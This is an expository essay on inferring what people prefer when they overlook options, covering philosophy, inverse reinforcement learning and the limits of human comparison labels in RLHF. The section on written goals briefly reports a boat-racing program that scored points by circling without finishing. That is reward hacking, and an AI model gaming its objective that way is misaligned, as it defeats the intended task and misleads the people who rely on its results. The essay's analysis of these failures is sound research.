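The experiments support the first premise only in part. People do respond to incentives, but they also think of months that earned them points even in a task that has nothing to do with points. The second premise holds only if the person knows the option exists. The third is mistaken because the value of an option is different from the value of considering it. The person who ignored the safe option worth 5.5 thought that considering it wouldn't improve her choice enough to be worth the effort, not that the option was bad. An observer can respect her decision not to consider it without concluding that she dislikes it.

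The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Preferring one option to another means ranking it higher when comparing the two.
2. Someone who ignores an option hasn't compared it with anything.
3. What she would choose if she noticed the option shows how she would rank it, and therefore what she prefers.

The third premise is the weak point because it assumes that noticing an option changes only her ability to compare it. She may still have false beliefs about the option, or noticing it may tempt her or change her tastes.

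Philosophers and economists have tried to solve this problem by asking what a person would want under better conditions. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The philosopher Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), asked what a fully informed version of the person would want her actual self to want. The following four cases show where these theories of *informed preference* give different answers from the two simpler arguments.

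A reader who has never heard of a novel can't have judged it unworthy of her attention, so the argument for counting inattention as evidence of preference doesn't apply. She may have decided that searching for unfamiliar novels is a waste of time, but that judgement doesn't depend on how good this novel is. We can tell whether she would prefer it only from what she would choose if she knew about it.

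A recovering gambler walks home by a longer route so that he won't pass a casino. If a friend pointed it out, he would go in. If we judged him by what he would choose once he noticed the casino, we would have to say that he prefers gambling to going home, even though he chose his route to avoid gambling. His inattention clearly reflects something he values. Harsanyi could reply that a man who is strongly tempted isn't in a good state of mind for choosing. Railton's version fits even better, because a well-informed adviser who cared about the gambler would want him not to think about the casino at all.

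An observer might be able to detect this case. The gambler takes a longer walk to avoid the casino, which a person who had merely overlooked it would have no reason to do. A record of his evenings at home wouldn't show this, but a record of his routes might. Whether he has considered the casino also depends on which decision the observer has in mind, since he did consider it when he planned his route.

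People sometimes dismiss an option because of a false belief about it. Many of the drivers in Hauser's account ruled out an American car maker because of its older vehicles, so they never learned that its new models were good. Given what they believed, it was sensible to skip its showroom, but that doesn't show that they would dislike the new cars.

Pointing out the cars may not be enough either, as with the reader who judged a novel by its cover. An observer would first have to correct the driver's belief about reliability. Theories of informed preference are most useful in cases like this, although someone still has to decide which facts are relevant and make sure they are true.

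**An option liked only after exposure.** A drinker might dislike her first two glasses of retsina but love it by the tenth. She will choose ordinary red over retsina if we ask her after one glass of retsina, but she will choose the retsina if we ask after ten. Both choices result from noticing and tasting the retsina, and neither rests on a false belief about how it tastes to her at the time.

Informed preference doesn't settle this case, because it isn't clear whether being informed includes having drunk the ten glasses. If it does, almost any acquired taste might count as something she already prefers, including tastes she would now be horrified to acquire. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel raised the related difficulty that some experiences change a person so much that nobody could have a vivid, first-hand understanding of every possible life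 at once and compare them fairly.

The library's window display could separate taste from attention only if it didn't make anyone like the novel more, but repeated exposure might make people like it more. Already having an option can have a similar effect. Dean, Özgür Kıbrıs and Yusufcan Masatlioglu report in *Limited Attention and Status Quo Bias* (2017) that laboratory results made sense only if being the current option changed both what people noticed and what they preferred. An observer could record every choice the retsina drinker made before her tenth glass without finding her love of retsina, because she didn't love it yet.

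## Inferring an agent's goals when the observer is wrong about its options

Engineers who want a machine to serve someone's goals can write the goals down or have the machine infer them by watching the person. Written goals are often wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a program trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which learned to score highly by crashing round in circles and never finished the course.

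*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for inferring an agent's *reward function* from its behaviour. A reward function gives a number of points to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and looks for behaviour that earns many points. A machine that knows the reward function can act sensibly in situations where nobody has shown it what to do, and it can outperform the person it watched.

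Ng and Russell's first algorithms, in 2000, assumed that people act optimally. Most later ones assume that people make random errors, and that better courses of action are exponentially more likely. If a person can choose any course of action in the set C, the chance of choosing ξ is

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi' \in C} e^{\beta r(\xi')}}$$

where r is the total reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the best course. This is the logit rule again, with whole journeys in place of novels, and its denominator is again a claim about which options the person had in view. Programmers often put in every course of action that was physically possible.

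### A driver who has not heard of the motorway

Suppose a man drives to work along the coast, which takes 30 minutes. A new motorway would take 20, but it hasn't occurred to him to use it. An observer considers two explanations equally likely at first. Either he is in a hurry, and the motorway is worth 2 units more to him than the coast road, or he loves the sea, and the coast road is worth 2 units more. With β at 1, a driver who knows both roads takes the better one 88 percent of the time. The observer's confidence that he loves the sea depends on what she assumes he knows:

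| Observer's assumption | After one drive along the coast | After five |
|---|---|---|
| He knows both roads | 88% | 99.995% |
| He knows only the coast road | 50% | 50% |
| Even chance that he knows the motorway | 63% | 60% |

In the first row, the observer becomes almost certain of something for which she has no evidence. In the last row, her confidence falls slightly as she watches. Even a driver who loved the sea would take the motorway about one day in eight, so after five days without seeing him take it, she thinks there is a 79 percent chance that he doesn't know it exists.

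That suspicion depends entirely on the assumed rate of error. If drivers never made errors, both a sea lover and a man who had never heard of the motorway would take the coast road every day, so her confidence would stay at 67 percent however long she watched.

### Inferring ignorance and preference together

The last row of the table is a small version of what Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did. Their observer considers many possible agents, each with its own preferences, beliefs about the world, rate of random error and tendency to give in to temptation. It then works out how probable each agent is, given the behaviour:

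$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{agent}) \, P(\text{agent})$$

They model temptation by dividing the value of an outcome at delay d by 1 + kd. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person walking towards a vegetarian café stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way, although another doughnut shop was nearer to where she started. She may have given in to temptation, liked the second shop better, or not known that the nearer one was open. Evans and colleagues count an agent as not knowing if it assigns less than a 15 percent chance to the shop being open. They asked 31 people to explain the walk in their own words, and the three explanations their model rated highest were also the three people gave most often. One participant wrote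 that the person did not know there was a closer shop.

In another test, the agent chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model estimated a 59 percent chance that the agent preferred the café, because on the third occasion it had taken a longer route that avoided temptation. Among 50 people, 54 percent agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split. Agreement with people is also a weak test of accuracy, because it shows only that the model reproduces their guesses. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

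Researchers extended this work in two ways, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Some added more human failings to the model by hand, and others tried to learn from data how people fall short. The first approach can find only the failings that researchers have included, so an observer who hasn't allowed for ignorance of the motorway will never infer that the agent doesn't know about it. An argument by Armstrong and Mindermann poses a problem for the second approach.

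### Can simplicity separate wants from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and errors. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Watching for longer then adds nothing.
2. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly this behaviour. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed behaviour will do. Every reward function therefore fits, just as unrestricted attention fits any choices.
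3. The observer can't play safe either. Whatever it does, under some reward function its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.
4. Scientists who have too many explanations usually prefer the simplest. Measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function.
5. No pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour in one step.
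6. Some absurd pairs consist of little more than that description, so they are among the simplest.
7. A sensible pair is probably longer, so a preference for simplicity favours the absurd ones.

For the driver, the pairs look like this:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Nothing matters | Always takes the coast road |
| A point for doing whatever he in fact does | Earns as much as possible at each step |
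| Minus a point for doing whatever he in fact does | Earns as little as possible at each step |
| Time on the road is bad | Plans well, but overlooks the motorway |
| Time on the road is good | Tries to do badly, and overlooks the motorway |

The first three pairs are absurd, and the fourth is sensible. The fifth reverses both parts of the fourth, and the two reversals cancel out, so the driver's behaviour is the same. Reversing a pair adds only a few symbols, so comparing pairs by simplicity barely helps to distinguish a person's goals from their opposite.

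Step 7 is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons for it. First, a sensible pair has to specify the size of every human bias in every situation. Second, people from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and even one person's view changes between occasions, so the division must contain information that isn't in the behaviour. Third, people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for making the division.

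These reasons show that the sensible pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the absurd ones. If people's brains contain something like goals and something like a planner, the sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. The absurd pairs would then have to contain the sensible one plus a few symbols. Those symbols could matter, because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits would make an absurd pair about a thousand times less likely than the sensible one.

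This reply is somewhat convincing for the first three pairs, though nobody knows whether brains are arranged the way it requires. It is less convincing for the fifth, because a programmer can describe the same driver as seeking rewards or as avoiding costs, and which description is shorter depends on the programming language.

Another objection, that the argument would also rule out physics, fails because physicists can test their laws by changing the starting conditions of an experiment. This can expose a false "law" that explains the history of the universe by simply listing everything that happens. No experiment on the driver can do the same for a false pair, because every pair in the table predicts the same behaviour in every situation.

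People also constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they include views about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) argues that we can still know something about people's goals. One assumption he suggests is that people often don't think of courses of action they have never seen before, which is what the driver's observer needs. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases teach an algorithm enough to make use of psychology papers and novels. In his pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. For instance, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for chocolate,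 and he argues that this bias is formally very close to a taste. An algorithm could then classify the labelled examples correctly but make serious mistakes on other cases.

Commenting on Armstrong's article, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, since some biases affect one more than the other. This might expose a temptation, but it wouldn't help with the driver, who will approve of his route as long as he hasn't heard of the motorway.

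Theorists have since studied how wrong an observer can be about the planner before inferring the wrong goals. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive exact conditions for each of the standard models of behaviour. They regard some error as unavoidable because no simple model can fully capture how people's preferences relate to what they do.

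### Which wrong choice sets do harm

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies errors in the denominator directly. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

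They sort such errors by how the robot's assumed set of options compares with the human's real one, and by whether the human could have chosen the best option in either set. They leave out cases where the human does something the robot thought impossible, because the robot can then tell that its assumptions are wrong.

To measure the harm, they simulated people and robots on four 20-by-20 grids containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated human demonstrated the best route in its set, and the robot inferred how the human felt about lava and about time spent on the grid. The robot then planned its own route. *Regret* is the reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the human's real options. Each class had 24 trials, and the letters and numbers are Freedman and colleagues' labels:

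| Class | Options the robot assumes | Who has the best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the human's | Both | 0.04 |
| A2 | All of the human's, and more | Both | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the human's, and others | Both | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of the human's, and more | Only the robot's set | 0.23 |
| B3 | Some of the human's, and others | Only the robot's set | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because the robot's mistaken beliefs often led to the same route. Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two means are equal in size and opposite in sign. Swapping the human's set with the robot's turns an A1 case into an A2 case. If the human would choose the same option from either set, the swap also turns any loss into an equal gain, so misjudging the set is harmless on average when both orders are equally likely.

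Overlooked options violate the condition about choosing the same option, since the driver would have taken the motorway if he had known about it. They therefore belong in the B classes, where the losses were larger. However, the evidence for those two means is weak, because neither is quite two standard errors above zero and the worst trial in B3 had a regret of 24.7.

The logic behind the B3 result is more convincing than the average. Suppose a driver hates wasting time but knows only a village road, which takes 40 minutes, and a mountain road, which takes 50. He takes the village road, unaware of a 20-minute motorway and a 30-minute bypass. An observer who starts undecided between a driver who loses a unit of reward for every ten minutes and one who gains a unit will conclude the following:

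| Roads the observer thinks he considered | Odds |
|---|---|
| Village and mountain (correct) | 2.7 to 1 that he dislikes driving |
| All four (B2) | 2.7 to 1 that he likes it |
| Motorway, bypass and village (B3) | 7.4 to 1 that he likes it |

In the last row, he seems to have chosen the slowest road available. Adding the mountain road helps because his rejection of it is the only evidence that he dislikes long drives. A person who considered just one option, as the peanut shopper and the coastal driver did, rejected nothing, so their choice can be the worst in the robot's set even in class B2.

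Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes the mild class A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This is reasonable advice when the robot may have left out options the human rejected, but poor advice when the human may have missed a good option, because adding that option to the assumed set makes it look as if the human rejected it. Freedman and colleagues drew most of their choice sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

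In a fifth grid, the simulated human had a realistic bias. It considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they took "goal" to mean the end of the task. The human therefore overlooked the best route, which avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Because the robot assumed that the human had considered and rejected this one route, it badly misjudged what the human wanted, and its regret was 0.67.

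### When the person is still learning

The driver may discover the motorway next month. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about the preferences of someone who is still finding out what works, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers.

They first assume only that the person is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that the average loss per decision, compared with the best behaviour in hindsight, shrinks towards zero. In a single repeated choice, an observer can then do almost as well as the learner by recommending whatever the learner did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total reward is at most one unit below the learner's. With many situations, the gap is at most one unit per situation.

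The observer may learn nothing beyond the preferred action in each situation. Suppose someone takes the coast road every day. This is no-regret behaviour if the coast road is worth 1 and every other road 0, but also if all the roads are worth the same. The observer can't distinguish these cases however long they watch, so their estimate of the rewards can stay wrong by a fixed amount forever.

The observer can infer more under the stronger assumption that the learner follows the logit rule using its current estimates of the rewards, and that those estimates approach the truth. The observer can then estimate the differences between rewards from how often the learner takes each action. If someone takes three roads on 60, 30 and 10 percent of days and β is 1, the first road's reward is 0.69 higher than the second's and 1.79 higher than the third's. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the error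 in these estimates shrinks as the observer keeps watching, and they give a bound on it.

The bound is loose for actions that the learner seldom takes. For these three roads, even if the learner already knows the true rewards, the bound on the error after a thousand days is about 3 units with 95 percent confidence, which is more than any difference between the roads. After 100,000 days it is about 0.4. The actual error would usually be far smaller, around 0.1 for the rarest road after a thousand days.

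When there are many situations, the guarantee weights errors by how often the learner visited each one. A situation that takes up one step in 10,000 gets a weight of 0.01, so the observer could be badly wrong about it without violating the guarantee. The guarantee is therefore of little use if a machine must later act in an emergency the person never faced.

Neither result covers a good option that the learner never notices. The driver who never discovers the motorway loses ten minutes every day, so his average loss doesn't shrink and he isn't a no-regret learner. The other guarantee applies only after the learner has tried every available action in a situation at least once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that real people don't fit the logit assumption exactly, because it requires them to eventually estimate the value of everything perfectly.

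### People who plan only a few steps ahead

A person may also know every option and still not think far enough ahead to see where each one leads. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) allow for this by assuming that a person has one reward function but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. They tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway.

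| | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Next action predicted correctly, standard method | 55% | 63% |
| Next action predicted correctly, limited foresight | 65% | 72% |
| Next action predicted correctly, copying with no reward function | 69% | 79% |
| Correlation between the two methods' reward functions | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Limited foresight clearly improved the predictions but changed the inferred goals much less. Two runs of the new method from different random starting points produced reward functions that correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87, hardly more than the agreement between the two methods. Copying predicted best without inferring any goals, so predictive accuracy can't show that a method has found the right goals.

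The results separate what people want from what they do. In each of ten kinds of situation on the crossing task, the inferred reward function favoured walking forward over waiting, but participants waited more often in six of them. That makes sense if they wanted to cross but had to let cars pass. The study can't check the inferred reward functions directly because nobody knows the participants' true ones.

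Other recent methods also build a limited planner into the inference. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a robot infers a person's intentions by reasoning backwards from a planner that makes mistakes. It represents those intentions as short computer programs, which include subgoals and the order in which to do things.

### Drivers who leave the ice out of the picture

The method closest to the problem of overlooked options comes from Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. In their model, a driver plans with a simplified picture that contains only some of the objects on the road. A picture C is worth the reward that the driver will really earn by planning with it, minus one unit for each object it includes:

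$$\text{Value}(C) = V(\text{plan made with } C) - |C|$$

Drivers usually choose high-value mental pictures of the road, but they also have habits, such as ignoring ice. A driver with a moderate habit ignores a patch of ice where slipping would do little harm but still notices one beside parked cars, while a driver with a strong habit drives over both.

An observer who assumes that drivers pay full attention might conclude that a driver who overlooks ice likes it. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether the standard method could explain the behaviour this way. They simulated 100 journeys by a driver who tended to ignore ice, then fitted a model that included a bonus for driving on ice and allowed the driver's error rate and patience to vary. The model still failed to reproduce the behaviour. The simulated driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the driver in the best-fitting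 model, who liked ice, mostly crossed the first and sometimes never reached the destination.

So an observer can tell from behavior whether someone overlooks something or likes it, at least if the observer limits which rewards are possible. If the standard method had allowed a separate reward for every move in every place, it could have matched how often the driver made each move. The result would again have been one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs, in which the driver likes doing whatever he does.

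Banerjee and colleagues then tried to recover the habits of 1,000 simulated drivers. This worked fairly well for traffic cones and ice, but less well for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers notice the car whatever their habits, so their driving gives little evidence of those habits. In more realistic traffic scenes, recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, 12 minutes of simulated driving was enough to estimate three other habits.

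All of this behaviour came from simulated drivers who followed the model, and each driver kept the same picture for a whole journey. The observer also knew the drivers' rewards from the start. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes how to choose test situations that reveal the most about a planner's limits, which could reduce the driving needed. But Banerjee and colleagues leave open how to infer rewards and attention together, as the coastal driver's observer must.

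## Comparison labels used to train AI systems

Someone watching the coastal driver had to guess which roads he knew about. A company training a chatbot can avoid this guess by showing a person two answers and asking which is better.

Chatbots run on large language models, which start by learning to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains, a model with only this training tends to reproduce whatever the text contains, including harmful and biased material. Developers can't correct this with a formula for a good answer, because nobody can write one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents human preferences as a substitute for the formula. The procedure usually has four steps:

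1. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts.
2. People called raters look at two answers at a time and choose the better one. Each choice is a *label*.
3. The developer trains a *reward model*, a second model that gives every answer a score, to predict the raters' choices.
4. The developer adjusts the chatbot by reinforcement learning so that its answers score higher.

Developers call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, with scores r in place of utilities. Each label adds a penalty, and training makes the average penalty as small as possible:

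$$\text{penalty} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. When 73 percent of raters choose the same answer, scoring that answer 1 higher gives the smallest average penalty. When raters split evenly, the average penalty is smallest if the reward model gives both answers the same score.

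*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical project with 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, four to eight answers to each prompt and three raters per pair of answers. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the labels directly, so any problem with the labels also affects the chatbot.

### Human labels in 2026

Leading developers still pay people to compare answers. Anthropic engages workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Google (2026) also lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of Gemini's training. These statements do not show how many labels people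 produced or how much the labels influenced the finished models.

A chatbot can also depend on comparisons that its developer never collected. *Rufus-Air* (2026) gathered no new human labels and instead scored its chatbot's answers with an existing reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) built the family of models it came from using preferences that people and AI curated together. If the original raters missed something, that gap can carry over to every chatbot later trained against the same reward model.

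Other developers replace human raters with an AI judge. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a judge costs a tenth as much and agrees with people 85 to 90 percent of the time. This agreement is evidence that the judge's labels are correct only where the people's labels were correct.

### What a rater can miss

A rater who sees two answers side by side can't overlook either of them, so the consideration set is the whole menu. This removes the problem that made novel A look unpopular in the library, but a rater can still miss a feature of an answer.

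Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to summarise a thirty-page lease. It writes two summaries that read equally well, but one wrongly gives the notice period as one month instead of three. A rater with a few minutes will probably miss the mistake, so she will have considered both summaries without considering the difference she would care about most.

Raters also can't prefer an answer that the model did not write. The best summary might warn the tenant that one clause is unenforceable. If the model includes this warning in one summary out of a hundred, a set of eight summaries has about an 8 percent chance of containing it. In the other 92 percent of cases, the labels contain no evidence that anyone would want the warning. Adding raters would not help, because they would see the same eight summaries.

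The reward model must score kinds of answers that people never saw if they turn up later. *Rufus-Air* took only the prompts from an older set of comparisons, and its reward model scored new answers that no rater had compared. When a kind of answer is unfamiliar, the reward model extrapolates from the kinds that people saw.

### Close or hidden

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proposes a model of raters who miss features. Let Δ be the *true difference* in value between two answers, meaning the difference a rater would find after taking in everything relevant. The log odds that a rater chooses the first answer are

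$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

The *attention multiplier* β measures how strongly the true difference affects the rater's choice. It is never negative, and when it is zero, the difference has no effect on the choice. The *default term* η covers influences unrelated to the true difference, such as the order of the answers or an attractive layout. It has nothing to do with the default option in a shop.

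The formula comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which β is one divided by the cost of information. Xing shows that the formula holds exactly in one special case and otherwise assumes it as an approximation.

In the lease example, very different situations can give the same nearly even vote:

| Situation | True difference | Attention multiplier | Default term | Votes for the better summary |
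|---|---|---|---|---|
| One summary is slightly clearer | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 52.5% |
| One has the wrong notice period, which few raters check | 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 52.5% |
| More raters check, but the wrong summary looks neater | 2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 52.5% |

Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A Bradley–Terry reward model gives the two summaries nearly equal scores in every row, although in the last two rows raters who paid full attention would choose the better summary 88 percent of the time. We would see the result in the second row if one rater in twenty checked the notice period and the rest split evenly.

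A common way of cleaning the data makes this worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends discarding pairs on which fewer than 70 percent of raters agree. With three raters, only unanimous pairs remain. If raters choose independently, this removes three-quarters of the pairs on which opinion is evenly split, whether the options are close or the difference between them is hidden. But it keeps many pairs on which raters missed the same flaw. Suppose 80 percent of raters choose a summary with the wrong notice period because it looks neater. All three raters choose it 51 percent of the time and reject it 0.8 percent of the time, so a 4 to 1 majority for the wrong summary becomes 64 to 1 in the cleaned data.

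### Right majorities and a wrong ranking

A low attention multiplier would do little harm if it were the same for every pair, because all the scores would shrink by the same factor and stay in the right order. Unequal multipliers can change the order, as Xing shows with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0.

In the lease example, B and C might have the same layout, so a rater can compare them line by line and easily spots the mistake in C. Summary A is organised differently, which makes it hard to compare with either. One version of the example has no default terms and the following multipliers:

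| Pair | True difference | Attention multiplier | Votes for the better summary | Votes implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

For each pair, most raters choose the better summary. But if the developer collects the same number of votes on each pair, the best-fitting scores are 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. The chatbot would then learn to write summaries like B, even though 60 percent of raters preferred A to B.

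This happens because the fit combines each answer's wins against all its opponents. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons. B wins 64 percent because it easily beats C, whose flaw is easy to see next to B, and those wins raise B's score.

Collecting more votes in the same proportions would make the developer more confident in this ranking without changing it. But if the developer collected twice as many votes on A against B as on each of the other pairs, A would come first, even though no rater had changed their mind. The learned ranking therefore depends on how many votes the developer collects on each pair as well as on what people value.

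### The cycle test

Xing gives a test for whether any set of scores could reproduce the votes. If every answer has a single score, the differences around a loop must cancel:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

Xing proves that scores matching every vote exist exactly when the log odds add up to zero around every loop. In the example, the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A. They add up to 2, so no scores can reproduce all three votes. If the attention multiplier were 1 for every pair, the log odds would be 1, 1 and −2, which add up to zero.

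Votes that pass the test can still be misleading. Suppose raters always add 1.5 to the value of an answer with bullet points, whatever its content. The votes still pass because the bonus cancels around every loop, as a real difference in value would. The fitted score then equals the true value plus the bonus, so a bulleted summary scores higher than a plain one that is better by 1. The diner who never noticed the soup passed a consistency test for a similar reason, since such tests can't distinguish a constant bias from a preference.

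Many prompts can't be tested at all. If raters compare only two answers to a prompt, there is no loop.

### What the labels can't separate

A developer might hope that a more flexible model could recover the true values, the attention multipliers and the default terms together. Xing proves that it can't do so from votes alone. Choose any values $v_i$ and any multipliers, then set each default term to whatever is left over:

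$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$$

The model now fits the votes perfectly. For instance, C could be the best of the three summaries, with a value of 2, and A the worst, with a value of 0, and all the raters' multipliers could be 1. The votes in the table would still fit if the default terms favoured A over B by 1.4, A over C by 2.4 and B over C by 3. This account of the raters is implausible but consistent with their votes. The coastal driver's observer had the same problem with a planner that could take any form.

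If the developer can rule out default terms, each majority shows which of the two answers is better, but not by how much. For example, Summary A could be worth 100 instead of 2 if the multipliers for its two pairs were about 0.004.

To solve this, the developer needs a restriction on attention and defaults, or evidence from outside the votes, such as how long raters took to decide. More votes or a larger reward model won't solve it, and a prior belief about the values only selects one of the explanations that fit the votes equally well.

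### The price of low attention

Suppose the developer somehow knows the attention multiplier and that there is no default term. Low attention is then only a matter of cost, but the cost rises steeply. To tell whether the true difference is δ or −δ with at most a chance α of being wrong, Xing proves that the number of votes n must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

The multiplier is squared, so a tenfold fall in attention requires about a hundred times as many votes. With a true difference of 1 and a 5 percent chance of error, the numbers are as follows:

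| Attention multiplier | Votes for the better answer | Fewest votes any method could need | Votes needed if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 325 | About 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 32,400 | About 108,000 |

At $2 a vote, deciding a single pair of answers by majority would cost $22 in the first row and about $216,000 in the last. Three raters per pair are far too few for either of the lower rows.

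Choosing pairs more carefully doesn't remove the limit. If raters are evenly split because nobody can see the difference between two options, extra votes provide no information about it, even though the Bradley–Terry model implies that votes on evenly split pairs are the most informative. Xing extends the result to methods that choose each new pair based on earlier votes. These methods are also limited by the total amount of attention behind the labels.

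These calculations treat the multiplier as known, but in practice it isn't. Extra votes then determine only the product of attention and true difference, not either one separately.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Some evidence suggests that attention multipliers vary a good deal between people. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgements in which 25 people decided which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle affected the log odds of a correct choice six times as much for the most sensitive person as for the least. At a difference of one step, this means the most sensitive person chooses correctly 94 percent of the time and the least sensitive 61 percent. The true differences were known because the experimenters set the angles, but the variation could come from eyesight and effort as well as attention.

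Xing looked for signs of the problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two models and say which is better. The data covered 57,477 contests among 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31 percent, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

Xing then found that 4.2 percent of the variation in the log odds came from loops that don't cancel, which no set of scores can produce. Random noise also creates some cycles, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting scores. The cyclic share averaged 2.5 percent in the simulations and was below 3.5 percent in 95 percent of them. The chance of noise alone producing a share as high as the real one was 0.008.

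We can therefore be fairly confident that giving each model a single score can't fully explain these votes, but the discrepancy is small. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise, and a vote carries at most one bit. The evidence is also weaker if ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The treatment of ties matters because a tie may be how a rater responds to a difference they can't see.

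The result also does not show that attention is the cause. Xing warns that pooling different raters and prompts can produce the same pattern. Suppose a third of raters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The votes form a cycle even though every rater is consistent and overlooks nothing. Pooling prompts can also produce a cycle if one model is better at code and another at poetry.

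When the votes were split by subject, the cyclic share was highest for coding prompts, at 8.1 percent against 4.5 percent expected from noise, but this difference was not statistically significant. It fits the idea that code is hard to check, though mathematics can also be hard to check and showed no excess.

### Errors that raters miss

Experiments with planted errors show more directly what raters overlook. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of similar answers to 100 factual questions. They then changed one to three facts, such as a name, number or date, in one answer from each pair without changing the style. One altered answer lists possible sabotage among the causes of the Tower of Pisa's lean.

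Three raters judged every pair. They preferred the more accurate answer in 63 percent of comparisons and the less accurate one in 19 percent, and called the remaining 18 percent a tie. If raters who found no error either called a tie or guessed, then raters found an error in only about 44 percent of comparisons. This is a rough estimate, because some may have noticed an error and still preferred the answer containing it for another reason.

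An AI judge did no better with simple instructions. Findeis and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to pick the better text, and it chose the accurate one 63 percent of the time. More detailed instructions raised this to 78 percent.

Raters also respond to how much work it takes to report an error. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who checked labels suggested by an AI system. They left more mistakes unmarked when they had to correct each one they marked. The effect was weak, but in the direction that rational inattention predicts.

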